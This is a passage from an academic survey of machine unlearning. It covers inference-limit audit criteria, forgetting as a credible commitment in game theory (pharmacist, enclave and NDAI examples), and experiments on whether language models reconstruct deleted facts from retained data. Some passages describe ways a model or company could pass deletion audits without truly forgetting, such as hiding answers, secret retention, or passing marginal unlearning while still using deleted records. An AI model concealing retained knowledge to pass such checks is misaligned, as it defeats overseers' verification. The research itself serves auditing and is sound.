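Pufferfish and the database contract both require someone to model how the data arose. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer define a limit on inference that an auditor can check with only the released model and the original data. They object to the retraining reference because outsiders cannot verify it. An auditor would have to compare the released model with a retrained model that usually doesn't exist and would differ on every run. If the company may use fresh randomness each time and doesn't have to follow its original training procedure, it could produce outputs that pass the comparison without deleting anything. Training logs and recorded random seeds might hold the company to that procedure, but Xu and Strohmer regard such schemes as fragile and easy to fake.

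In their audit, a fair coin decides where an input comes from. On heads, the auditor draws it from the retained data. On tails, she draws it from a mixture in which a share α comes from the forget set and the rest from the retained data. The share should reflect how large the forget set is. She runs the input through the model and shows an observer only the output. The model satisfies ε-marginal unlearning if, for every set S of outputs that can occur,

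| log [ P(tails | output in S) / P(heads | output in S) ] | ≤ ε

Because the coin is fair, the observer starts at even odds, and ε limits how far any output can move them.

In practice, Xu and Strohmer train the model to keep the mutual information between the output and the coin low, which gives a weaker guarantee. If the mutual information is at most 0.0001 nats, their formula ensures that at least 97 per cent of outputs change the odds by a factor of at most 2.72, but it ensures a factor of at most 1.11 for only about 72 per cent of them.

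One of their theorems connects this criterion with retraining by limiting how much the overall distribution of answers can differ between the unlearned and the retrained model when both receive inputs from the original training data. The limit is the sum of three terms. The first shrinks as both models get better at predicting the retained data, the second shrinks with the mutual information, and the third is the difference between the retrained model's answers on the retained data and on the mixture. If each model's average excess loss is 0.01 and the mutual information is 0.001, the first two terms add up to about 0.19. The probability of a given kind of answer could then differ by about 19 percentage points even if the third term were zero.

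A result in the opposite direction shows that a retrained model can fail the criterion only if its outputs can change with its inputs faster than a certain rate. Xu and Strohmer conclude that a well-behaved retrained model will satisfy the criterion. But that rate depends on the data and may be low, so an ordinary retrained model could exceed it and fail the audit.

The criterion can still hold when R implies F, but then it does not protect F. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 files and the auditor sees only the disease that the model outputs. The model outputs Parkinson's for one in a hundred of the other patients, and always for the woman who asked for deletion. With α at one in 10,000, the probability of the output "Parkinson's" is 1 per cent on heads and about 1.01 per cent on tails, so the model passes with ε at about 0.01. This fits Xu and Strohmer's aim of removing only the information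 in the forget set that the retained data do not already support.

But the model would pass by the same margin if its answer came from the deleted diagnosis and the hospital had done nothing to make the model forget it, because one patient's answers are too few to stand out among those of 10,000. The auditor might detect more by checking the model's exact probabilities. She could also raise α, but at α = 1 she would compare the deleted patient directly with everyone else. Even a perfectly retrained model would then fail, because it can still infer Parkinson's from the prescription.

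A model can likewise use all three records to answer the deleted question with odds of 64 to 1 and still satisfy marginal unlearning, provided that the same answer is common enough for other inputs. Marginal unlearning doesn't require the company to delete the records or add noise. It needs no assumptions about how the records relate to the fact, because it limits inference about where an input came from, not inference about the fact.

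Xu and Strohmer's separate definition for removing a feature, such as gender, does limit inference about a fact. It requires the model's outputs to be independent or nearly independent of the feature, even when other data could serve as a proxy for it. This suits a recruiter who wants gender to play no part in hiring. But if the hospital applied the definition to Parkinson's, the model would have to stop recognising the disease in any of its patients.

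### Who chooses the distributions

The obvious objection to a limit on belief is that the result depends on Θ, and people can disagree about Θ. A company might argue that the second and third records are copies of the first. Then seeing all three moves the odds by a factor of only four, so the company could keep them and report that it had met its limit. A critic who thinks the records are independent would calculate a factor of 64. Agreement among the three records would do little to settle the dispute, since copies always agree and independent records of this quality agree about half the time.

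Kifer and Machanavajjhala acknowledge that their framework permits a bad privacy definition if someone includes only one set of beliefs or leaves out reasonable ones. They rely on the expert to prevent this. In a deletion case, the expert may well work for the company, which saves money and keeps a better model if Θ is narrow. The framework also leaves open whether the limit should be four, two or ten.

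A defender can reply that a company also chooses a Θ when it reads its retraining certificate as a guarantee about the fact. That Θ is the set of distributions in which F and R are independent, which excludes both the company's and the critic's accounts of the three records. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues observed that authors often leave this choice unstated. If the choice is stated, the critic can challenge it. The company and the critic can argue about whether the records are copies, and a regulator can ask for the source of each one.

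This reply works against anyone who claims that retraining keeps a fact secret, but not against the narrow view, whose guarantee takes R as given and so needs no Θ. An assumption can also be false even when it is stated openly, so a small β calculated from a convenient Θ could reassure the patient more than an honest statement that the hospital still holds her prescription.

The company can make its promise harder to dispute by widening Θ, but its answers become less accurate. If it publishes only the majority answer and wants to keep a factor of four, it must reverse that answer 12 per cent of the time if the records match the truth 80 per cent of the time, 18 per cent if the match rate may be as high as 90 per cent, and 20 per cent if it assumes nothing. Assuming nothing adds little error to a single answer, but if a model has to answer questions about thousands of patients, it would leave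 each answer barely better than a coin toss, so the hospital has to defend a narrower Θ.

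## Forgetting as a commitment in strategic games

So far, the person who wanted something forgotten has been the person it described. But the person who forgets may also benefit if others can see him do it, because they then deal with him differently. A pharmacist who visibly forgets each day's customers can promise them that buying today will not raise their price tomorrow. The promise helps him only if customers can rely on it, so his later prices must not depend on the forgotten purchase. The three views of unlearning differ in how much assurance they give these customers.

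### Perfect recall and coarser information

Game theorists draw a game as a tree in which each branch is an action and each path from the start is a history. An information set is a set of histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. The player must have the same options after each of these histories, because otherwise the player could use the options to tell them apart.

A player has perfect recall if any two histories in the same information set contain the same sequence of his own information sets and actions, so he can always tell apart histories that he could once tell apart. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates imperfect recall with a footballer who picks a side for her penalty before the whistle and has forgotten which one by the time she kicks.

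Forgetting merges information sets. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) calls one game a coarsening of another if the two have the same tree and payoffs and each information set in the first is a union of sets from the second. Before forgetting, the pharmacist has separate information sets for "he bought" and "he didn't buy". Afterwards, one set contains both.

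A player who acts alone loses nothing by remembering, since he can ignore what he knows, but when other players are involved, memory can hurt everyone. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice considers giving her savings to an investment bot called Bobble, which starts with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a little compensation, but if it cheats later, it keeps all her money. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over behaves honestly throughout, because an attempt to cheat would probably come during the trial and fail. A bot with perfect recall would behave well in the trial and then steal the money, so Alice refuses to use it and both of them lose.

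### An option to forget

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, start from a game with perfect recall and give one player an extra option, X, which they imagine as a pill that erases chosen memories. He can take it once, before any of his moves. It changes nobody's payoffs, and the other players see him take it. Five conditions govern what he can tell apart afterwards:

1. If he does not take X, his information sets stay as they were. He always knows whether he has taken it.
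2. X never adds information. If he can tell two histories apart after taking it, he could also have done so without it.
3. The order of his information sets stays transitive, so if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C.
4. If he cannot tell two histories apart and the same actions then follow in both, he still cannot tell them apart, provided that he has the same options after each.
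5. The effect of X does not depend on when he takes it.

Schlegel and Sun use this option to address a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer will not pay for information before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay afterwards. In their example, an American agent in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB pays through an intermediary and holds him while it checks the list. If it does not want the list, its officers take X, he returns the money and they release him. If it keeps the list, it can make him take X so he cannot sell the names again.

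A small version of this trade has four possible states of the world. In two of them, the buyer needs to know the state to choose the right action. In the other two, the buyer's choice doesn't matter, but a third party would pay to know which of the two it is. If the buyer refuses to pay only in these last two states, he can infer that one of them holds because he remembers taking X. He still doesn't know which, so the seller can sell that information to someone else.

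In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), software agents trade in much this way, inspecting information on behalf of buyers and forgetting whatever they do not buy. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) objects that inspection does not put buyer and seller on equal terms, since the inspecting agent may lack other information correlated with what it is buying. Correlated information is also a problem after the agent has forgotten. To check a list of names, the KGB would have people on it followed, and the surveillance reports would still be in its files after the officers took the pill.

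### What the fourth condition leaves out

Schlegel and Sun's fourth condition is narrower than their summary of it, which is that a player who forgets something cannot remember it later. The condition covers only histories that continue in the same way. Just after the officers take X, they cannot tell a history in which the list named a certain clerk from one in which it did not. The next morning, a surveillance report on the clerk arrives only in the first history. The continuations now differ, so the condition no longer applies, and the officers can infer that the clerk was on the list.

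The proviso about options leaves a similar gap. A pharmacist who sold his only box of pills yesterday has none to sell today, and he can work out why without remembering the sale.

None of the other four conditions closes these gaps. A modeller can close them by leaving the report out of the tree, or by placing both histories in one information set despite the report. Either way, the modeller stipulates what the player has forgotten rather than deriving it from the records that remain.

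Another of Schlegel and Sun's examples shows how much this stipulation can matter. A mafia extorts a different business every day, and kills owners who offer too little to scare later owners into paying more. If all the owners take X together in front of the mafia, they can no longer respond to past murders, so there is an equilibrium in which they offer little and the mafia accepts. But the local newspaper in the example reports every murder in detail. An owner who had taken X could read the back issues, and the mafia would again have a reason to kill. Bobble would be in a similar position if it could check whether it was holding real money.

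### The forgetful monopolist

Schlegel and Sun credit their clearest numerical example to Wei Dai. A pharmacist sees the same customer today and tomorrow. The customer wants at most one pill a day and cannot store pills. A pill is worth the same to him on both days, and this value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The pharmacist does not know this value, has plenty of stock, and wants to maximize revenue over the two days.

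Suppose first that the pharmacist remembers whether the customer bought today. Let p be today's price and c the lowest value at which the customer buys today. After a sale, the pharmacist knows that the value is at least c, and the best price tomorrow is c if c is at least one half. After a refusal, he knows that the value is below c, and the best price is c/2. A customer whose value is exactly c gains c − p today and nothing tomorrow if he buys today, or c/2 tomorrow if he waits. These are equal when c = 2p, so a customer buys today only if the pill is worth at least twice today's price to him.

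The expected revenue has three parts, namely today's sales, tomorrow's sales to the same customers, and tomorrow's sales to customers who waited:

p(1 − 2p) + 2p(1 − 2p) + p · p = 3p − 5p²

This is highest at p = 0.3, where it equals 0.45.

| Value to the customer | Probability | Today at 0.3 | Tomorrow | Contribution to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | Buys | Buys at 0.6 | 0.36 |
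| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30% | Waits | Buys at 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Below 0.3 | 30% | Refuses | Refuses at 0.3 | 0 |

(The formula printed in *Conditional Recall* swaps two of the probabilities and would add up to 0.39, but the total of 0.45 that it gives is correct.)

If the pharmacist takes X, he forgets each day's dealings and will know no more about the customer tomorrow than he does today. The customer therefore has no reason to turn down a pill that is worth its price to him. The best price is 0.5 on both days, and expected revenue is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, a ninth more than when the pharmacist remembers.

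Economists have found the same effect in related models. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, study a two-period model in which a seller tries to learn what a repeat customer will pay. Because customers hide how much they value the product, the seller often does best to set prices from which it learns nothing useful. *The Curse of Knowledge* concludes that a monopolist who can recognise groups of customers by their past purchases earns more by not collecting that information.

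The customer in the pharmacy has to believe the guarantee of forgetting, but only the pharmacist benefits from it, through extra revenue. Anyone who values the pill at more than 0.3 is worse off than with a pharmacist who remembers. For example, a customer who values it at 1 gains 0.7 on the first day and 0.4 on the second from the pharmacist who remembers, a total of 1.1, but only 0.5 on each day from the one who forgets, a total of 1.

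The pharmacist also has a reason to cheat. If customers believed he had forgotten but he secretly remembered, he could offer the pill at 0.25 tomorrow to anyone who refused it at 0.5 today. His revenue would rise to 0.5625, until customers noticed and began to wait for the lower price. A promise to forget is therefore not credible, so Schlegel and Sun need the other players to see him take X.

### A ledger in the back room

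Schlegel and Sun do not consider a pharmacist who has other records. Suppose we add to their example that the shop keeps a stock ledger and that only this customer buys the pill. The pharmacist takes X in front of the customer and really does forget. The next morning, the ledger shows either one box fewer or the same number.

Reading the ledger costs the pharmacist nothing and helps him set a better price, so the customer expects him to read it. After a sale, the pharmacist will again charge more, so the customer holds back today exactly as he would with a pharmacist who remembers. The best prices are again 0.3 today, then 0.6 after a sale and 0.3 after a refusal, and revenue returns to 0.45. X merged two information sets, and the ledger separated them again without violating any of the five conditions. In unlearning terms, exchangeability fails because the ledger would have looked different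 if the customer had not bought.

Suppose instead that the ledger survives the night only with probability q, which both sides know and which does not depend on whether there was a sale. If the ledger is gone, the pharmacist charges 0.5. The same reasoning as before gives a maximum expected revenue of (8 + q)/(4(4 + q)).

| Chance that the ledger survives | Best price today | Lowest value at which the customer buys today | Expected revenue |
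|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.494 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.472 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.450 |

AI agents with long-term memory can also keep records that reveal what they were meant to forget. In the *MemCut* (2026) experiments, a system can delete a disclosure and everything derived from it but still hold other pieces of conversation that are evidence for the same fact. An agent with access to tools might also look up yesterday's payments.

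### What the other player can rely on

On the narrow view, the pharmacist has done everything he should. His memory of the sale no longer influences him, and it would add nothing to what he can learn from the ledger. That conditional guarantee is useless to the customer, whose purchase changed the ledger and will still raise tomorrow's price. The customer's own purchase produced the remaining evidence, so the narrow view can't be defended here in the usual way, by saying that the evidence came from other people.

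The view that forgetting a fact also requires deleting whatever implies it does better. Under this view, the pharmacist must burn the ledger too, and if he does so in front of the customer, revenue returns to 0.50. But if other people also buy the pill, the stock count only makes it more likely that this customer bought one. A rule based on strict implication would then not require the pharmacist to delete the count, although the count could still affect his price.

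A limit on what an observer can learn comes closest to what the customer needs. Here the observer is the pharmacist, who is also the forgetter, and the secrets are "the customer bought" and "the customer didn't buy". Suppose that whatever the pharmacist sees tomorrow is at most e^β times as likely under one secret as under the other. His price depends only on what he sees, so the same limit applies to each possible price. The customer's expected gain tomorrow can therefore differ by at most a factor of e^β between buying today and waiting. Waiting can increase that gain by at most 10.5 per cent if β = 0.1, and not at all if β = 0.

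The limit works only if Θ contains the right beliefs. If the pharmacist knows that the customer is rich, he has evidence that the customer probably bought the pill, even with the ledger gone. But refusing to buy today would not change that evidence, so it gives the customer no reason to wait. Θ should therefore contain the beliefs of someone who knows what the pill is worth to the customer and thinks the customer could have either bought it or refused. The ledger is still evidence about the purchase for such a person, but the customer's wealth is not.

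Even so, a small β is enough to make forgetting credible but can be stricter than the game requires. If the ledger survives one night in ten, the largest possible shift in the odds is infinite, because a surviving ledger settles the question. Yet the pharmacist loses only about 1.2 per cent of his revenue, because the customer cares about the average price he expects to pay.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) applies a similar test to language-model agents. It notes that deleting a memory record can leave the content in compressed summaries and in the model's cache. Its audit therefore searches for the deleted text and also compares the agent's later actions with those in a counterfactual version of the run. The comparison is the right kind of test for another player, who has to respond to what the agent does.

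Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe a medical AI that looks for blood donors. People may refuse to tell it about their health unless it deletes what it learned about everyone it rejects. But if the clinic keeps both its appointment book and its list of accepted donors, anyone who compares them can see whom it rejected. Deleting the medical answers hides why a candidate was rejected, but a candidate who also wants to hide the rejection itself still has a reason to stay away.

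### Deletion inside attested hardware

People cannot take X, but Schlegel and Sun suggest that software can come close by running in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that hides a program and its data from the machine's other software, including its operating system. Outsiders can check which program is running through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a digest, a short fingerprint of the program inside the enclave.

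*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave to solve Arrow's problem for inventors and investors. Each side sends an AI agent into the enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the enclave releases the idea and the payment. Otherwise it deletes the session. For example, an invention might be worth 0.5 with investment and 0.2 to the inventor alone. Without protection, she reveals nothing and keeps 0.2, because an investor could take the idea without paying. In the enclave, the agents split the gain of 0.3 equally, so she receives 0.35 and the investor receives 0.15.

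Unlike an ordinary deletion, this one is verifiable by the other side and also removes everything the program derived from the secret during the session, as long as none of that left the enclave.

Attestation does not show that a program behaves well. If the program is proprietary, an outsider learns only that a program with a certain digest is running, as *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) warns that such a program could copy a user's data out of the enclave. Imamura proposes running automated audits of the source code inside another enclave and linking the results to the digest, so that the developer does not have to publish the code. The developer can still run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the other side should specify in advance which audits it requires.

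The hardware also has limits. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers do not promise full protection against physical attacks, so the other side must still trust whoever holds the machine. Stephenson and colleagues allow for breaches by dividing a secret among several providers. By their formula, if a breach at any one provider has a 50% chance of being detected, a secret is safe if it is worth no more than the penalty when one provider can read it alone, or no more than 21 times the penalty when three must collude. An inventor with a more valuable secret should reveal only part of it.

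Even a perfect enclave cannot delete evidence outside it. Suppose an investor's agent would have bought any workable battery design except one that uses lithium. If the inventor's design is workable and the enclave reports no deal, the investor can infer that the design uses lithium. The pharmacist has the same problem if his pricing program runs in an enclave and deletes each day's session, but reads the shop's stock ledger every morning. To restore the revenue of 0.50, he would have to prove that the program receives no input that depends on yesterday's sale. He could instead have the program attest to a fixed price of 0.5, without forgetting anything. Forgetting is more useful when the right action depends on facts that nobody knows in advance, as when an investor must judge an idea.

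The other side must also respond to the proof. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to sell inventions and had another model score their disclosure from 0 to 1. Over 2,000 runs, the average score was 0.30 when the models were told there was no enclave and 0.45 when they were told, without proof, that there was one. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, so the unsupported claim increased disclosure about six times as much as the proof that followed it. A failed attestation reduced the average to 0.09. All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation, but they reacted very differently to a successful one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's score fell by 0.53. The enclave and the attestations were simulated, and a low score might reflect caution in bargaining as well as distrust.

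## How often retained facts restore the forgotten one: experiments on language models

The examples of the patient's prescription and the pharmacist's ledger show that retained data can reveal a deleted fact, but both are invented, so they don't show whether this is common. Experiments on language models give some idea of how often it happens, although in many of them we can't tell whether the model inferred the fact from R or never properly forgot it.

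### Residual memory and inference from retained data

Suppose again that models trained on all the hospital's files name the patient's illness correctly 99 times in 100, and that models retrained on R do so 90 times in 100. The hospital uses an approximate method that takes less computation, and its model is right 95 times in 100. A model trained without any of her records, including the prescription, would guess correctly once in 100. Of the 95 correct answers, 5 then come from residual memory, which is the influence of F that the method failed to remove. Another 89 come from inference from R, and 1 comes from guessing.

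In general, residual memory is the accuracy of the unlearned model minus that of the retrained model. Inference from R is the accuracy of the retrained model minus that of a model that has seen neither F nor the clues to it. A tester who has only the unlearned model can measure its accuracy of 95 but cannot tell how much comes from each source. All three views count the 5 from residual memory as a failure but disagree about the 89 from inference, so the relevant experiments are those that isolate inference from R.

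Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model for this purpose, so some train small models from scratch. Others fine-tune an existing model, either on a set of invented facts with some left out or on documents that give clues to a fact but never state it.

### Deducing a fact from its neighbours

Wu and colleagues built their deep-unlearning benchmark by fine-tuning four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on the 400 relationships in their invented family network and 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birth years. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, and checked which other facts each model retained.

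The experiments tested four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the target less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does this more gently and limits how far the model can drift. The task-vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. "Who's Harry Potter", named after the books its inventors tried to remove, also uses an overtrained copy, but only to lower the probability of words that the copy favours.

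Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other damage, but removing enough related facts to block the deduction was much harder. On Llama 3 8B, it removed 73 per cent of a minimal deep unlearning set while keeping at least 80 per cent of all other facts. When the researchers pushed it to remove at least 80 per cent of the set, it kept only 72 per cent of the rest, losing nearly 200 unrelated facts for one request. On Llama 2 7B, the corresponding figures were 75 and 77 per cent. Most of the damage was to other family relationships. Gradient ascent kept only about 60 per cent of these, compared with more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts.

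These results show how clumsy the methods are, but nobody in the experiment inferred a forgotten fact. The score comes from applying the 48 rules to a list of the facts the model still retains. A model retrained perfectly on R would also score badly, because it would retain every fact except the target. If the smallest set that blocks the deduction has five members, retraining removes only one of them, for a recall of 0.2. That is a fault in retraining if unlearning a fact means also removing whatever implies it, but on the narrow view it is the right score.

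Two of the same researchers later worked on a study of real facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, object that fixed rules miss evidence that only makes a fact more likely. They took 200 facts for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. Their test has three steps:

1. Use an unlearning method on the target facts.
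2. Ask the unlearned model about neighbouring facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as possible answers. Collect the ones it affirms that form a path of up to three links between the two things in the target. The model may be quite unsure of them, since the threshold admits an answer of "yes" with a probability of only one half.
3. Give the collected facts, with the model's confidence in each, to a stronger language model. This judge scores from 0 to 5 how surely the target follows.

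A method's effectiveness is the average proportion by which this score falls after unlearning. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also computed effectiveness with the judge seeing only the target and the model's confidence in it.

One target was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a complex in Toronto. Unlearning greatly reduced the model's confidence in this fact. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the target from these two facts. The inference is a good guess, helped by the word "Architects" in the firm's name, but not a deduction, since an architect may work for a property company without designing every building it owns.

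Wei and colleagues report 40 comparisons, covering five unlearning methods, two ways of updating the weights, two ways of phrasing the targets and two models. Counting the supporting facts lowered effectiveness by at least 20 per cent in 33 of them and by more than 30 per cent in 27. However, many of the largest percentage falls were in cases where the method had hardly worked. One method's effectiveness fell by 74 per cent, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. In the 12 comparisons where effectiveness was at least 0.5 before the supporting facts were counted, it fell by 2 to 31 per cent, with a median of about 15 per cent.

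Only two of those 12 also left at least 80 per cent of the model's answers about other neighbouring facts unchanged. In the better of the two, a version of NPO on Llama 3, the direct score was 0.69 and the score with supporting facts was 0.59. The method removed 94 per cent of the supporting facts and left 94 per cent of the other answers unchanged. This is encouraging for removing a fact together with its support, although one good result out of 40 may be partly luck.

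The researchers compared the judge's scores on 50 targets with the ratings of three doctoral students, and the two correlated strongly. But the judge had an easier task than a real observer because it was given the fact to look for. An observer who wanted to know what B+H Architects designed would have to compare Brookfield Place with every other building the model associates with the firm.

The study also has no model trained without the targets, which would be hard to arrange for facts from Wikipedia. If an unlearned model still affirms the target itself, the study counts this as a path of one link, so residual memory can also raise the judge's score. The clearest evidence for inference therefore comes from individual cases such as the architects. That case and the finding that facts the model is unsure of can still help the judge both favour a limit on what observers can learn, because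 such clues change how likely the target seems without proving or disproving it.

### Questions that depend on the forgotten fact

Another kind of test asks about the consequences of a forgotten fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns single facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books into questions that follow six logical patterns. For example, if a model should have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, a question might ask on which continent he held citizenship. The question does not mention France, so the model must supply that step itself.

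They tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their measure, forget quality, is the percentage by which accuracy falls after unlearning. A value of 100 means the model no longer gets any of the questions right, and a negative value means its accuracy rose. The table gives the Llama results for gradient ascent, the task-vector method, and a newer method that shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set.

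| Pattern | What the model must do | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Recall the fact | 72.0 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| Hypothetical syllogism | Follow a chain of facts | 82.8 | 63.5 | −16.3 |
| Modus ponens | Apply a general rule to a case | 76.7 | 52.7 | −54.8 |
| Modus tollens | Reason back from a consequence that is false | 88.6 | 27.6 | −43.9 |
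| Disjunctive syllogism | Eliminate the other options | 33.3 | 34.9 | 71.0 |
| Leibniz's law | Recognise the same thing under another name | 69.1 | 39.8 | 61.5 |
| Conjunctive composition | Find what meets two conditions | 74.7 | 69.4 | 72.5 |

Earlier benchmarks mostly used direct questions and chains. The task-vector method reduces accuracy on those by about 60 per cent, but by less than 30 per cent on questions that reason back from a false consequence. Testing only the first two kinds would therefore make the method seem twice as effective as it is on the third. The weak points also differ between methods. Gradient ascent does worst on elimination, while attention shifting does well on it but makes the model more accurate on three of the other patterns. Qian and colleagues also found that simple attacks, such as repeating key words from the question, could recover many of the forgotten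 answers.

Most of this is probably residual memory. The chain about Louis Joseph leads from the forgotten fact, his citizenship, to the continent, so it gives no way to recover the citizenship from other facts. A model that had lost his citizenship and had no other evidence for it could only guess the continent. Some guesses would be right, especially if the question offers a few options and the model can rule some out, but telling how many would require a retrained model. Where guessing does not explain the correct answers, the methods have not removed the influence of F, so they fail even on the narrow view.

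Shah, Hu and Le (2025) ask in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (since revised) whether well-connected facts survive unlearning more often. They drew one network of the people, places and events in the Harry Potter books and another of US senators who served between 2000 and 2010, linking items that appear together in the text. A prompt gets a high "entanglement" score if it names many items close to the most prominent ones. Each item's contribution is multiplied by 0.85 for each link between it and a prominent item.

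They tested four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, on 1,200 prompts in each domain. Before unlearning, models recalled facts more often when the prompt had a high score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with "Who's Harry Potter", the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other answers, it was negative in all eight combinations of domain and model, at −0.14 to −0.25, meaning that better-connected facts were recalled less often. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights, so each step of gradient ascent damages many of them at once.

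To test for a causal effect, they reworded prompts to raise or lower the score without changing the question. Raising the score of poorly connected prompts increased the rate of correct answers from 11 to 69 per cent after unlearning with "Who's Harry Potter", but reduced it from 13 to 4 per cent after unlearning with gradient ascent.

Rewording has a large effect, but this does not show that R restored anything. Raising a prompt's score means naming more people or events, such as a particular bill instead of "the legislation", so the new prompt contains clues that the old one lacked. Most connections in the network are also between facts in the same domain, all of which the developer was trying to remove. The study is evidence that one method leaves ways to reach forgotten material, and that auditors who ask vague questions can overestimate how much a model has forgotten. It gives little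 support to any of the three views.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, provide the control these studies lack. They trained small open models, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. For each of 45 combinations of model and random seed, they also trained a reference model on the same stream of text without the forget set. In 43 of the 45, the reference model showed no more sign of knowing the forgotten facts than of knowing invented facts that no model had seen. The retained facts evidently offered no useful clues to the forgotten ones, so the experiment measures almost nothing but residual memory.

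Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely it matches a retrained one on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung also tested 820 unlearned models on new phrasings. Models rated adequate by the usual test still gave the forgotten facts a loss 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned them, a factor of about 17 in probability. On a stricter test that used new phrasings, 498 of the 820 models failed because they retained knowledge. Of the 322 that passed, only 28 per cent were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, within a margin of 0.93 nats, which is about as much as independently retrained models can differ from one another.

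A model can pass even this stricter test when the forgotten answers are only hidden. Yang and Yeung deliberately hid them by lowering their scores in the model's output, and the altered model passed the full set of tests in 12 of the 45 combinations. Low accuracy after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the answers were removed. High accuracy is also poor evidence that the model inferred them from R, since a factor of 17 can arise even when the retained facts contain nothing to infer from.

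### Models that never saw the fact

The opposite experiment removes residual memory by training a model without F from the start. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this for passages of text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if a model, given the first 25 tokens, produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters had memorised 151,598 such passages. They then deleted these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

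With every exact copy deleted, the new models could still complete up to 40 per cent of the passages. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data. A famous quotation, for instance, may appear elsewhere with different punctuation, so a filter that looks for identical text misses it. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, the proportion the models could complete fell to about 1 per cent, or roughly 1,500 passages for the same model. Most of the remaining passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

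This is direct evidence that R can restore F after exact retraining. However, the 40 per cent is a share of memorised passages only, and models tend to memorise text that appears many times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the test on another model and notes that much of the text such a model can complete is software licences and other boilerplate, so a private letter that exists in one copy would be much less likely to be restored.

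Both retrained models are successes on the narrow view, since neither trained on the deleted passages. The fall from 40 to 1 per cent supports the view that related data must also be deleted, because it shows that deleting them can work. But the filter that achieved this deletes any stretch of text that shares five tokens with any memorised passage, so it will also remove a lot of unrelated text.

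Liu and colleagues also tried to make a model complete a text it had never seen by fine-tuning it on damaged versions. In one test, they took a post about how language models split up text and replaced about half of its tokens with random ones, differently in each version. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly. The versions together contained the whole post, but each mostly kept only short fragments, so a search for long shared passages would have found little or nothing. Such data are unlikely to arise by accident, but the result shows that someone could deliberately use them to get round a deletion.

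*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tests whether language models can infer a fact that no document states, which goes further than copying a text from its fragments. Treutlein and colleagues ran the study because a developer might censor dangerous knowledge from the training data but leave hints scattered across other documents. In their best-known task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and an unknown place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but none of the statements identified it.

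Several distances to known cities together determine where a hidden city is, though any one of them leaves a whole circle of possible places. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that the model could not rely on a close neighbour or match memorised figures. They trained it on five hidden cities at once, with 5,045 statements about each. When asked to name a hidden city, with none of those statements in the prompt, the model was right 56 per cent of the time on average. When asked to choose between a typical food of the right country and foods of neighbouring countries, it assigned a probability of 57 per cent to the right one.

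A second task shows that models can also combine many pieces of weak evidence. The researchers trained models on the results of single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by 8/7, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3, so each flip is weak evidence. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were seldom accurate when asked for the exact bias, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave that answer a higher probability. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4.

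GPT-3.5 did much worse when up to 200 of the statements were in its prompt instead of its training data, and it essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. It therefore seems to have inferred the hidden facts during training, rather than by recalling the statements when questioned. If so, retraining on R can store a fact in the weights even though F has been removed.

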